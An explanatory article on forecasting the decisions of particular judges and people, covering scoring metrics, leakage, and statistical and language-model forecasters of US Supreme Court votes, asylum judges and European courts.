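# How Well AI Predicts the Decisions of Particular People, and What Follows

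## What it means to predict one person's decision

Predicting a particular person's decision means estimating, before they act, which of the available options they will choose. Lawyers have long done this informally about judges. Social scientists began using computational methods to do it in the 1940s and 1950s, according to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026). Researchers now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to forecast the decisions of judges, other officials and ordinary members of the public. Much of the work concerns the US Supreme Court, where nine justices vote on several dozen cases a year and leave long public records. Prediction also matters outside the law, because an AI system that acts for someone has to predict what that person would want, and anyone who can predict a person may be able to influence them.

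A typical question is how Justice Clarence Thomas would vote in *Thompson v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2025. A lower court had upheld a man's conviction for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits. The statute punishes "false" statements and does not mention misleading ones. A language model that Stiglitz had trained on fourteen years of the Court's cases predicted that Thomas and Justice Samuel Alito would vote to uphold the conviction, but both voted to reverse.

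### Four layers of an answer

A forecaster could have used four kinds of information to predict Thomas's vote. The crudest is the base rate, which is how often votes go a given way, regardless of who casts them. In the term that included *Thompson*, 328 of 501 votes (about 65 percent) were to reverse, largely because the Court prefers to take cases it suspects the lower court got wrong. A forecaster who knew only the base rate would predict that Thomas would vote to reverse.

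A forecaster can also consider the tendency of the person's group. Thomas sits on the Court's conservative wing, and a forecaster who expects conservative judges to favour prosecutors would switch the prediction to affirm. The person's own tendency may differ from the group's. Stiglitz gives Neil Gorsuch, another conservative, as an example of a justice with some sympathy for criminal defendants. Finally, the forecaster can consider the facts of the case, here the wording of the statute. Stiglitz suggests that the model relied on Thomas's and Alito's general scepticism of defendants and gave too little weight to their textualism, the view that judges should apply a statute's words as written. This explanation of one wrong prediction is plausible, but nobody outside the Court can confirm it.

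The layers overlap. Thomas's textualism, for example, changes a forecast only when a statute's wording goes against the side he would otherwise favour. Some facts affect everyone alike, such as a lower-court error so plain that all nine justices would reverse the ruling. Knowing a person therefore includes knowing both their general leanings and how their responses to particular facts differ from those of others in the same group.

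Person-specific gain is the accuracy that information about an individual adds to a model's predictions, beyond what base rates and group membership provide. A researcher can measure it by giving two forecasters the same case file, then telling one only which ideological wing the judge belongs to and giving the other the judge's name and record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that always predicting "reverse" is right 65 percent of the time, and that accuracy rises to 70 percent with the judge's wing, 74 with the case file, and 77 with the name and record. The person-specific gain is three points. The model's maker can truthfully advertise 77 percent accuracy at predicting a named judge, although the model would be 74 percent accurate without the judge's name and record.

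In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four language models on every case argued in the Court's 2025–26 term. They concluded that much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices came from ordinary ideological alignment, and less from analysis of the case.

The measured gain from personal data can also depend on the metric. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ordinary people using digital twins, language models that each answer as one real person based on that person's data. Twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746 for accuracy, and twins with the person's answers to more than 500 questions scored 0.748, a difference that chance could easily produce. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do too, rose from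 0.145 to 0.197 but stayed weak. Accuracy barely changed partly because the researchers gave credit for near misses. Predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.833, and even random answers averaged 0.629.

### Scoring a forecast

*Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) distinguishes predicting whether the Court will affirm or reverse from predicting how each justice will vote. Case-level accuracy is the share of outcomes a model gets right, and vote-level accuracy is the share of individual votes. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the Court reverses by five to four and a model gets every vote right except one in the majority, it is right on 89 percent of the votes but predicts the wrong outcome. If the Court reverses unanimously and the model predicted a five-to-four reversal,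 it gets the outcome right with only five correct votes. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, adds that always picking the petitioner, the party that brought the case to the Court, can identify many winners while explaining little about the justices.

Neither kind of accuracy means much without the base-rate benchmark, the score for always predicting the most common outcome. Stiglitz's model got 74 percent of votes right in the 2024–25 term, nine points above the benchmark of 65 percent. The improvement still reflects a mix of group tendency, personal tendency and the facts of the cases.

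Accuracy has a further weakness when one outcome dominates, because a forecaster can do respectably without ever spotting the rarer one. The F1 score corrects for this. It combines precision, the share of a model's "affirm" predictions that turn out to be right, with recall, the share of actual affirm votes that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Researchers calculate the F1 score separately for "affirm" and "reverse" votes and can then average the two. Always predicting "reverse" has a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 1 on reverse votes, which gives an F1 of 0.79. It scores zero on affirm votes because it never predicts one, so its average is 0.40. Stiglitz's model scored 0.81 on reverse votes and 0.63 on affirm votes, an average of 0.72. Almost all of its advantage over always predicting "reverse" therefore came from correctly predicting some of the affirm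 votes.

Both measures treat a forecast as a yes or no, although many models output a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. If a model assigns a 90 percent chance to reversal and the justice reverses, the score for that vote is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If the justice affirms, it is 0.81. A 60 percent forecast would score 0.16 for a reversal and 0.36 for an affirmance, which is somewhat worse than the 90 percent forecast when the justice reverses and much better when the justice affirms.

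Stiglitz reports a Brier score of 0.17, about half the 0.35 that a forecaster would get by predicting reversal with certainty on every vote. That baseline is easy to beat, since no sensible forecaster claims certainty on a 65 percent base rate. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65 percent chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23. The model's error was roughly a quarter lower than that, which is still a real improvement.

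Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the votes that a model calls 70 percent likely to be reversals, for example, about 70 percent should be reversals. To check calibration, Stiglitz sorted the predictions into ten bands, compared the stated probability with the actual frequency in each, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of votes. The average gap was 0.058, or about six percentage points. Good calibration lets a user tell a firm vote from a doubtful one, but it is easy to achieve on its own. The forecaster who says "65 percent" every time is almost perfectly calibrated over the term, even though that forecast doesn't distinguish between justices or cases.

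### Testing on decisions the model has not met

All these scores are valid only if the model did not already have the answers in some form. The best protection is a held-out future test, which scores the model only on cases that came after all its training cases. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman built *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) around this kind of out-of-sample prediction. Stiglitz trained a model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and scored it on October Term 2024 (OT2024), which began in October 2024 and ended in summer 2025.

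The common alternative is to shuffle all the cases and set some aside at random. For a court, that gives the model other cases from the term it has to predict, and cases in one term share the same relations among the justices, administration's posture toward the Court, and public mood. A forecaster at the start of the term would have known none of this. Testing on a future term avoids this problem, but one term yields fewer than sixty cases, so a case-level score near 80 percent has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. A new justice or a shift in politics could also make the next term quite different.

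Leakage occurs when information about the answer reaches the model before the test, and it can be easy to miss. Earlier models of the Court used the date of the decision as an input, but a divided Court may take longer to decide, so the date can hint at the votes. Stiglitz excluded the date and used only information available by the end of oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers. Leakage can also occur in language models because their training text may already contain the result. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about two earlier studies of digital twins, which relied on well-known surveys and experiments.

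The material about a person can also contain the answer, and most people wouldn't call copying it a prediction. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them would. For a revised version in 2026, they screened all 54,694 pairings of survey items with interview questions and dropped 27 survey items that nearly duplicated something the interviewer had asked.

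The conclusions a result can support depend on how researchers obtained it. A backtest on past decisions shows whether a method would have worked, while a live forecast shows whether it works without hindsight. A survey comparing people with models of themselves can isolate how much accuracy improves from modelling the particular person. A randomised experiment can show whether acting on a prediction changes what people do.

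### The person's own inconsistency

People sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again later, so it is unreasonable to expect a model to predict every answer correctly. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest consistency, or how often the person repeats their own answers. If a model is right 68 percent of the time about someone who is consistent 80 percent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported a headline result of 0.85, based on almost these figures.

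A forecast made with no information about a person already scores well above zero on the normalised scale, so a score of 0.85 does not mean "85 percent of the way to knowing the person". In the revised study, participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer to each question, with no information about the individual, was right 59.3 percent of the time, a normalised score of about 0.75. Demographic facts raised raw accuracy only to 60.4 percent, while interviews and survey answers together raised it to 72.8 percent, a normalised score of 0.92. It is more informative to say that the personal material closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic forecast and the participants' own consistency.

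A model can in principle score above 1 on normalised accuracy, though retest consistency is still a sensible reference point for a person whose answers vary. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with some randomness, giving their favoured answer to each one 89 percent of the time. Their answers in two sittings will match about 80 percent of the time, because either sitting may record the less favoured answer. A model that always predicts the favoured answer will be right 89 percent of the time, and dividing that by the 80 percent consistency gives a normalised accuracy of 1.11.

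The correction is mostly unavailable for judges. Courts almost never put the same case to the same judge twice, so nobody knows how often Justice Thomas would repeat his own votes, or how much of a model's error in predicting them was avoidable.

### Prophecy and reasons

The idea that prediction is central to law is older than any of these methods. Its classic statement is *The Path of the Law* (1897), in which the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes asked readers to look at law as a "bad man" would, someone indifferent to morality who wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Such a man cares only what judges are likely to do to him. Holmes largely agreed with him, and wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a person who does certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court. Lawyers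 also make predictions when they reduce a story to its relevant facts. They leave out that a client wore a white hat when making a contract because they expect the court to act the same way whatever was on the client's head.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that theories reducing law to prediction describe it only from the outside. A judge deciding a case is not trying to guess their own decision. In a passage that the legal philosopher Finnis quotes against such theories, Hart wrote that a judge imposing a punishment "takes the rule as his guide" and treats the breach as the reason for the punishment. When a judge declares a rule valid, the declaration is part of the reason for the decision, not a prediction of it.

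Hart's objection still allows for forecasting. Someone who follows rules faithfully may be very easy to predict, and Hart wanted law to guide people's conduct, which it can do only if they can tell in advance what it requires. The disagreement is over what a failed forecast means. Stiglitz points out that if law is nothing more than the prediction of what courts will do, there is less law where predictions are poor. Hart can answer that the rule in *Thompson* did not change when the model misjudged two of the justices applying it.

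## Statistical models of judges before language models

Before language models, most researchers who forecast judges' decisions set aside the reasons given in opinions and looked for patterns in the judges' past votes. The better models correctly predicted 70 to 75 percent of Supreme Court outcomes, but the studies rarely show how much of that accuracy came from information about the individual justice.

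### Ideal points

Scholars have placed justices on a line from liberal to conservative since the 1940s. The modern method goes back to *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002), which estimated an ideal point for each of the 29 justices who served between 1953 and 1999. It used their votes to affirm or reverse in 3,450 cases on which the justices disagreed.

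The model treats the two possible decisions in a case as points on the same line as the justices. Affirming leaves the law at point a, and reversing moves it to point r. A justice with ideal point θ dislikes each result in proportion to the square of its distance from θ, and random noise stands for everything else that might affect the vote. The justice votes to reverse when

(θ − a)² − (θ − r)² + noise > 0

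Multiplying out the squares cancels θ² and leaves (a² − r²) + 2(r − a)θ + noise. If α stands for the first term and β for the number that multiplies θ, the probability of a vote to reverse is

P(reverse) = Φ(α + βθ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. Suppose that affirming would put the law at −0.5 and reversing would put it at +0.5, with conservative positions to the right. Then α is 0 and β is 2. A mildly conservative justice at 0.25 has a 69 percent probability of voting to reverse, a firm conservative at 1 has a 98 percent probability, and a firm liberal at −1 has a 2 percent probability. If β is close to zero, knowing the justices' ideology barely helps predict their votes.

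Martin and Quinn estimated all these numbers together from the votes. They also let each justice's ideal point change over time, by assuming that it equals the previous term's value plus a small random step. Harry Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed, started well to the right of centre and retired as one of the Court's most liberal members. The estimated probability that he stood further right in 1980 than in his first term was 0.00. The estimated probability that Potter Stewart stood further right in 1979 than in 1958 was 0.14, which is weak evidence that he moved at all.

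With drifting ideal points, the model matched 76 percent of the decisions, compared with 74 percent when the ideal points stayed fixed and a reversal rate of 63 percent. Martin and Quinn scored the model on the same votes they had used to fit it, so these figures don't measure how well it forecasts. In this form, the model could not forecast a new case, because α and β are specific to each case and researchers can estimate them only after the justices have voted on it. Ideal points suggest that Clarence Thomas is more likely than Stephen Breyer to take the conservative side, but predicting how either will vote also requires knowing where the case lies on the line.

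The model also leaves out most of what a lawyer would look at. Two justices with the same ideal point get the same prediction in every case, so Thomas's textualism in *Thompson* would count as noise. Martin and Quinn dropped unanimous cases because those cases provide no information about how the justices differ. A forecaster can't exclude them, since nobody knows in advance which cases will be unanimous.

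Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023) point out in *Measuring Political Preferences* that the model assumes justices vote for the result they like best, without bargaining with colleagues or anticipating how politicians will react. The line on which the model places justices may also measure something other than ideology. The paper reviews research in which judges on Norway's supreme court divided over how far to defer to the government, and judges on the European Court of Human Rights divided over activism and restraint.

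They also warn of circularity, since a score that comes from a judge's conservative votes can't explain those votes. The main alternative for the Supreme Court is the Segal–Cover score, which rates justices from newspaper editorials published before their appointment. It is available before a justice votes, but it never changes, and it works better for civil rights than for subjects such as tax. Martin and Quinn found that fixed ideal points had a correlation of 0.86, ignoring the sign, with how conservatively justices voted in civil rights cases, compared with 0.63 for the editorial scores. The ideal points had an advantage because they came from the justices' votes.

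### The 2002 forecasting contest

Martin and Quinn then joined two law professors, Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim, to predict decisions the Court had not yet made. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes a contest between a statistical model and legal experts over the term that began in October 2002. *The supreme court forecasting project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues) gives a longer account for lawyers.

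The model knew six things about each case:

- which regional federal appeals court, or circuit, it came from
- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, such as the federal government or an employer
- the type of respondent, the party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The researchers chose these features because they were available before oral argument and might matter. They built classification trees, which are branching series of questions that lead to a prediction, from the 628 cases the same nine justices had already decided together. One tree predicted whether a decision would be unanimously liberal, and another whether it would be unanimously conservative. If neither tree predicted a unanimous decision, or if both did, nine more trees predicted the justices' votes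 one by one, and some of those trees used the predicted votes of other justices.

Sandra Day O'Connor's tree shows how crude the method was. It first checked whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal direction, and if so, it predicted that she would vote to reverse. Two challenges to the University of Michigan's use of race in admissions reached the Court that term, one about the law school and one about undergraduates. The two cases had the same values for all six features, so the tree predicted reversal in both. O'Connor voted to uphold the law school's policy but against the undergraduate one because the two programmes weighed race differently, which none of the features recorded.

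The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted only cases in their own field and did not discuss a case with the other experts assigned to it. They received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and they could consult anything else they liked. They made their predictions before oral argument.

The model got 51 of 68 case outcomes right, or 75.0 percent. The experts were right in 101 of 171 individual predictions, or 59.1 percent. The two were about equally accurate on votes, at 66.7 percent for the model and 67.9 percent for the experts.

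The experts could match the model on votes and still do much worse on case outcomes because those usually depend on the justices in the middle. The experts were best at predicting the justices at the ideological extremes and worst at predicting O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote. The model did significantly better than the experts did on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist. Predicting John Paul Stevens correctly counted toward an expert's score on votes, but his vote seldom decided the case. The model simply predicted a liberal vote from Stevens in nearly every case.

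The experts did better than the model in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly involved narrow questions of procedure. In one, the issue was whether a statute prevented a defendant from moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. The model predicted a five-to-four reversal, while all three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously. Eight cases are very few, but the pattern makes sense because legal knowledge should help most where the justices have little political stake and the answer depends on the wording of a statute.

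The sixteen-point gap on cases probably overstates the model's advantage. When Martin and colleagues took a majority vote of the experts on each case, the experts were right in 40 cases, wrong in 21 and split in seven. Leaving out the split cases raises the experts' score to about 66 percent. If the experts had been right at the same rate in the split cases, the remaining gap could easily have been chance. The article also gives no score for always predicting reversal, so readers can't tell how far either side beat the base rate. Because of a programming error, the forecasts first posted on the project's website did not match the trees' real output. The researchers later replaced them, which makes the contest a slightly weaker test than a sealed prediction.

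The contest gives mixed evidence on how much prediction gains from modeling a particular person. The nine separate trees captured something about individual justices that specialists had missed, especially about O'Connor. But the trees gave equal weight to hundreds of past votes and used nothing that she had written.

### Random forests and boosted trees

The contest model worked only while the same nine justices sat together. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* removed that restriction with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. The forest began with 125 trees, gained five each term, and started over whenever a justice joined or left. It made predictions for about 28,000 cases and more than 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015.

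The inputs included the justice's identity, the parties, the issue and the lower court. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman also calculated how often each justice had voted to reverse, taken the liberal or conservative side, and dissented, and how far those rates differed from the Court's as a whole. Another input was the time between argument and decision, which a forecaster could update as the weeks passed. In the terms just before the study, nearly all of the ten fastest decisions each term were unanimous.

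The forest got 70.2 percent of cases and 71.9 percent of votes right. The researchers compared it with a rule that picks whichever outcome was more common in the previous ten terms. Always predicting reversal would be a poor benchmark over two centuries, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history. The ten-term rule got 67.5 percent of cases and 66.2 percent of votes right, so the forest did better by 2.7 percentage points on cases and 5.7 on votes. The comparison somewhat favored the rule, because the researchers had chosen the ten-term window with hindsight, knowing it worked well.

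As with Stiglitz's model, those gains reflect a mix of information about the case and information about the justice. The forest also correctly predicted only 48 percent of the votes to reverse.

The forest had beaten its benchmarks for more than a century, but under John Roberts, who became chief justice in 2005, it fell behind both the ten-term rule and always predicting reversal. This recent period matters most to a lawyer with a case before the present Court. The researchers could not tell whether the Court had changed in some lasting way. According to Stiglitz, though, older models' absolute scores on OT2024 were about the same as in their published tests.

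None of these models used information about what happened in the courtroom. *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees* (Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, 2019) added data from oral argument. *A Computational Analysis Of Oral Argument In The Supreme Court* notes that justices tend to ask more questions of the side they doubt. Even a count of who spoke to whom therefore gives some indication of the votes. A tree might split cases by whether the government is the respondent, then by whether the lower courts disagree about the law, and then by whether Kennedy spoke often during the argument.

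Boosting builds such trees one after another. Each new tree gives extra weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and the final prediction is a weighted vote of all the trees. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that their method outperformed existing models. Stiglitz says it was correct in 74 percent of cases and notes that it did not predict individual votes.

The improvement over the random forest's 70 percent is hard to interpret. Kaufman and colleagues tested their model on randomly chosen cases, which can overstate a model's accuracy, while Katz, Bommarito and Blackman tested theirs only on future terms. Information from oral argument very probably improves forecasts, but the four-point difference isn't a reliable measure of how much, because the two studies used different tests and different cases.

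### The FantasySCOTUS crowd

FantasySCOTUS is an online tournament, running since 2009, in which anyone can predict how each US Supreme Court justice will vote. Players earn points as in a fantasy sports league, and the first prize has ranged from a "golden gavel" trophy to $10,000. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed six terms of the contest, from 2011 to 2016, in which 7,284 people made more than 600,000 predictions about 425 cases.

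Only six members of the crowd took part in every term, and most played for only one. Unlike the experts in 2002, players could revise their predictions after hearing the oral argument and reading the commentary on it.

The study's headline accuracy of 80.8 percent is the best result from 277,201 rules for combining the players' predictions. The winning rule used the 22 most accurate players among those who had already predicted at least five cases, and weighted them by rank, so that the first counted about eight times as much as the twenty-second. A simple majority of all players was right in 66.4 percent of cases, barely more than the 64.6 percent from always predicting reversal. Following whichever player had been most accurate so far, with the same five-case minimum, gave 72.8 percent accuracy.

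Katz and colleagues ran each rule forward in time, using only the players' records from before each decision. Nobody in 2011 could have known which of the 277,201 rules would finish first, so the average rule is a fairer guide to what a sensible forecaster might have achieved. It beat the bet on reversal by 9.5 points, which puts its accuracy at about 74 percent. The gap between the simple majority and the average rule suggests that finding the good forecasters mattered more than gathering a large crowd.

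Accuracy averaged between 72 and 75 percent for every justice except Neil Gorsuch, who had cast only 14 votes. The gain over always predicting reversal varied more. It was 15.5 percentage points for Thomas, who voted to reverse less often than most of his colleagues, and 8.5 for Kennedy. Knowing a justice's general leaning would produce much of that difference, since Kennedy was near the ideological middle of the Court and Thomas was at one end.

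More recent crowds have predicted votes more accurately. Stiglitz reports that FantasySCOTUS correctly predicted about 80 percent of votes and 76 percent of cases in October Term 2024.

### Predicting one justice from the other eight

*Justice Blocks and Predictability of U.S. Supreme Court Votes* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2011) reports 83 percent accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes, the highest vote-level figure from this period, without using any information about what the cases concerned. The method predicts a missing vote from the other eight votes in the same case and the Court's earlier voting record. The Court announces all nine votes at once, so a forecaster never knows eight of them before the ninth.

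The method sorts justices into blocks that tend to vote together, and cases into blocks that tend to split the Court in similar ways. Many sortings could explain the same votes, so the method averages over them and gives the more plausible ones more weight. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo applied it to the first 150 suitable cases of each period from 1953 to 2004 in which the Court's membership stayed the same.

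A much simpler rule, which assumes that the missing justice sided with the majority of the other eight, already predicts 71 percent of these votes correctly. It is always right in unanimous cases. But the eight known votes reveal the outcome, which a forecaster has to predict. The experts in the 2002 contest predicted the wrong winner in 34.7 percent of that term's unanimous decisions.

The simple rule does badly when the Court splits five to four. If the missing justice was in the majority, the other eight are tied and the rule can only guess, so it is right half the time. If the missing justice dissented, the other eight favour the winning side by five to three, and the rule is always wrong. Averaged over all nine justices, the rule gets 28 percent of votes right, while the block method got 77 percent right in these cases.

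To check that the improvement came from stable alliances, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo shuffled the votes among the justices within each case. This kept each case's result and margin but removed any tendency of particular justices to vote together. The block method's accuracy fell to 71 percent, the same as the simple rule's. On the real Court, therefore, the justices' habits of agreement added 12 points to the accuracy of predicting the ninth vote from the other eight.

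The study is therefore useful evidence about group membership, but its results are a poor comparison with the 67 and 68 percent scored by the model and the experts in 2002, a comparison the study itself makes. It also shows that a justice can be easy to predict in one sense and hard in another. Stevens was the easiest justice for experts to forecast because he was reliably liberal, but he was relatively hard to predict with the block method because for much of his career he did not vote consistently with the same colleagues.

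### Asylum judges

US immigration courts are much better suited than the Supreme Court to comparing how different judges working alone handle similar caseloads. The nine justices hear the same cases together, whereas a single immigration judge decides each asylum claim. Many immigration courts also assign claims more or less at random, so judges in the same court should see similar mixes of applicants.

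*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared grant rates among judges who heard applicants of the same nationality in the same court. Colombians in the Miami immigration court had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and 88 percent before another. Differences in the strength of individual claims could hardly explain so wide a gap, so a forecaster who ignored the judge's name would lose much of the available information.

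Two studies in 2017 used such differences to predict decisions. Chen and Eagel trained a random forest on 492,903 asylum hearings held before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. The model classified 82 percent of cases correctly using only information available up to each decision. Most of its predictive power came from recent trends in decisions and the characteristics of the judge, and about a third came from details of the case, news events and information about the court.

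Dunn and colleagues tested how well a case's final outcome could be predicted on the day the case opened. Using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality, their model was about 80 percent accurate. It had no information about what had happened to the applicant, which the hearing is supposed to establish. Judges denied most claims over the period, so always predicting denial would also have been right more than half the time.

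Knowing who the judge is probably improves predictions more in asylum cases than at the Supreme Court. Asylum claims often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant, and the judge decides alone, without colleagues to moderate the result. Each judge also hears hundreds of comparable claims, which gives a model far more to learn from than a justice's few dozen votes a year.

### European judgments

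Researchers in Europe more often predicted outcomes from the text of judgments. Aletras and colleagues (2016) studied 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They trained a classifier on the words and topics in each judgment, leaving out the part that announced the verdict. Its average accuracy in detecting whether the Court had found a violation was 79 percent. The sample contained equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

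Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020) extended this approach to nine articles of the Convention. They used a support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary that best separates two groups of documents, and fed it short sequences of words. Its average accuracy was 75 percent, according to *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI assistance for settling disputes. When Medvedeva and colleagues trained the model on older cases and tested it on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent, the low end of which is not much better than a coin toss.

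*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) models individual judges directly, which neither earlier study set out to do. It uses 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. Zambrano trained separate models on individual judges' past rulings, one per judge, and a judge-blind model on rulings pooled from many judges. The pooled model has far more data, so it should do at least as well if judges apply the law uniformly. If outcomes depend on the judge, each single-judge model should predict its own judge's rulings better than the pooled model does, and should fail on other judges' cases.

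The results fit the second prediction. The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85 percent, compared with 82.63 percent for the judge-blind model, which was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to others. Zambrano gave the judges pseudonyms because French law restricts analysis of named judges.

He had deliberately chosen an area in which judges have unusual freedom. The French civil code lists factors that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but it doesn't say how to weigh them. The result is therefore weak evidence about areas with firmer rules. The highest score also comes from the best of many models, and some judges are easy to predict for simple reasons. Across the whole dataset, 67 percent of rulings placed the child with the mother, and a model of a judge who almost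 always ruled that way could score very well by predicting the same outcome every time.

### Limits of testing on past judgments

The European and French studies took their facts from documents the courts wrote after hearing the case. A judge who has decided that a father should have custody will naturally describe the evidence that supports this and may say little about the rest. Zambrano used language models to extract the facts of each case from the judgments, so his predictors relied on the facts the judge had chosen to include. Aletras and colleagues used the text of a judgment as an imperfect stand-in for what the parties had filed. It is imperfect because the applicant's lawyer can't consult the court's summary of the facts before the court has written it.

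Testing on later cases doesn't fix this, because later judgments have the same slant. Using only documents that existed before the decision, such as the lower court's opinion and the parties' briefs, avoids the problem. The six features used in the 2002 contest were crude, but they were all available before the decision. High accuracy on a court's own account of the facts may partly reflect how consistently judges write opinions rather than how well a model can predict their decisions.

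This kind of leakage may also exaggerate the effect of the individual judge. If each judge describes cases that end in shared custody in a characteristic way, a model trained on one judge's rulings can learn that habit and will then fail on rulings by a colleague who writes differently. The single-judge models would then be more accurate because of writing style, even if both judges would have made the same decision.

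Medvedeva and colleagues predicted the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65 percent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Each panel normally includes the judge elected from the country accused of the violation, so the surnames often reveal the country, and some countries lose far more often than others. The model may have learned something about how particular judges vote, but much of its accuracy could have come from identifying the country.

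The French data have a similar problem. In mainland France, the share of rulings placing the child with the father ranged across courts from 15 percent in Pau to 30 percent in Agen, and the share ordering shared residence ranged from 5 percent in Montpellier to 20 percent in Pau. A model trained on the rulings of one judge in Pau therefore also reflects the families, lawyers and customs there. Comparing it with a model trained on the other judges of the same court would show whether it had captured anything specific to that judge.

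Even within one court, judges may specialise or receive different kinds of cases. Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases, so the Miami comparison is stronger evidence about individual judges than a higher accuracy score from a national dataset. The 80 percent accuracy in Dunn and colleagues' study comes from courts across the United States, where a judge's name also identifies the city, so some of that accuracy may reflect differences between cities.

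## Language models as forecasters of Supreme Court votes

Language models can work directly from briefs, lower-court opinions and transcripts of oral argument, all of which exist before the Court decides a case. These documents contain the legal arguments, which older statistical models left out. The most detailed test so far is of the Experience Model, which Stiglitz described in April 2026.

### An early attempt with nine small models

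In *Blind Judgement*, Hamilton (2023) built nine versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one for each justice who sat between 2010 and 2016. He trained a shared model on the Court's unanimous cases, then trained a copy of it on each justice's opinions. Given the area of law and a short description of the dispute, each copy wrote an opinion and a decision. The forecast was the majority decision.

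The system was right 60 percent of the time on 96 test cases. Its accuracy for individual justices ranged from 50 percent for Antonin Scalia to 65 percent for Samuel Alito. A single model trained only on majority opinions scored 54 percent, so modelling the justices separately may have helped, but the difference is about six cases. The opinions the system generated cited precedents that did not exist.

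The test was also lenient. Its cases came from the same years as the training cases, and Hamilton took the descriptions of the disputes from the syllabus, a summary the Court publishes with its decision. His results are now mainly of historical interest.

### How the Experience Model works

Stiglitz started with about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes from the 2010 term, when Elena Kagan joined the Court, onward. For each case he collected the lower court's ruling, the transcript of oral argument, and the briefs from the parties and outside groups. He left out press commentary and other people's forecasts.

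Putting all that text into a model would obscure the useful parts, so he first had other large language models extract features from it. Some features describe the legal stakes, such as how adopting one rule over another would affect courts and agencies. Others record how often each justice questioned each side at oral argument, whether the questions were hostile, and who interrupted whom. He added basic facts such as the lower court, the area of law and the procedural stage to produce a structured file for each case.

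Stiglitz then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had made public, by continuing its training on examples of this one task. Each example paired one justice with one case file, and the model learned to output the probability that the justice would vote to reverse. He trained only a small set of added parameters, which took three or four hours on a single graphics processor. To get a steadier estimate, he ran every forecast several times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the results.

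Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024, before the test term began, so its training data could not have included the decisions it had to predict. But if any of the models that extracted the features had been trained on text from 2025, its descriptions of the stakes could have reflected how a case ended, even though it was given only the briefs. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but the test would be more reliable if every model predated the term.

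### From nine votes to one outcome

The model separately estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and Stiglitz combines the nine estimates by simulation. In each of 10,000 trials, the simulation draws a vote for every justice according to that justice's probability and checks whether a majority voted to reverse. The share of trials ending in reversal is the forecast for the case.

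Suppose that every justice has a 0.7 probability of voting to reverse and that the votes are independent. The probability of at least five votes to reverse is

P(at least 5 of 9) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k justices out of nine. The forecast probability of reversal is higher for the Court than for any single justice because affirming would require five unlikely votes.

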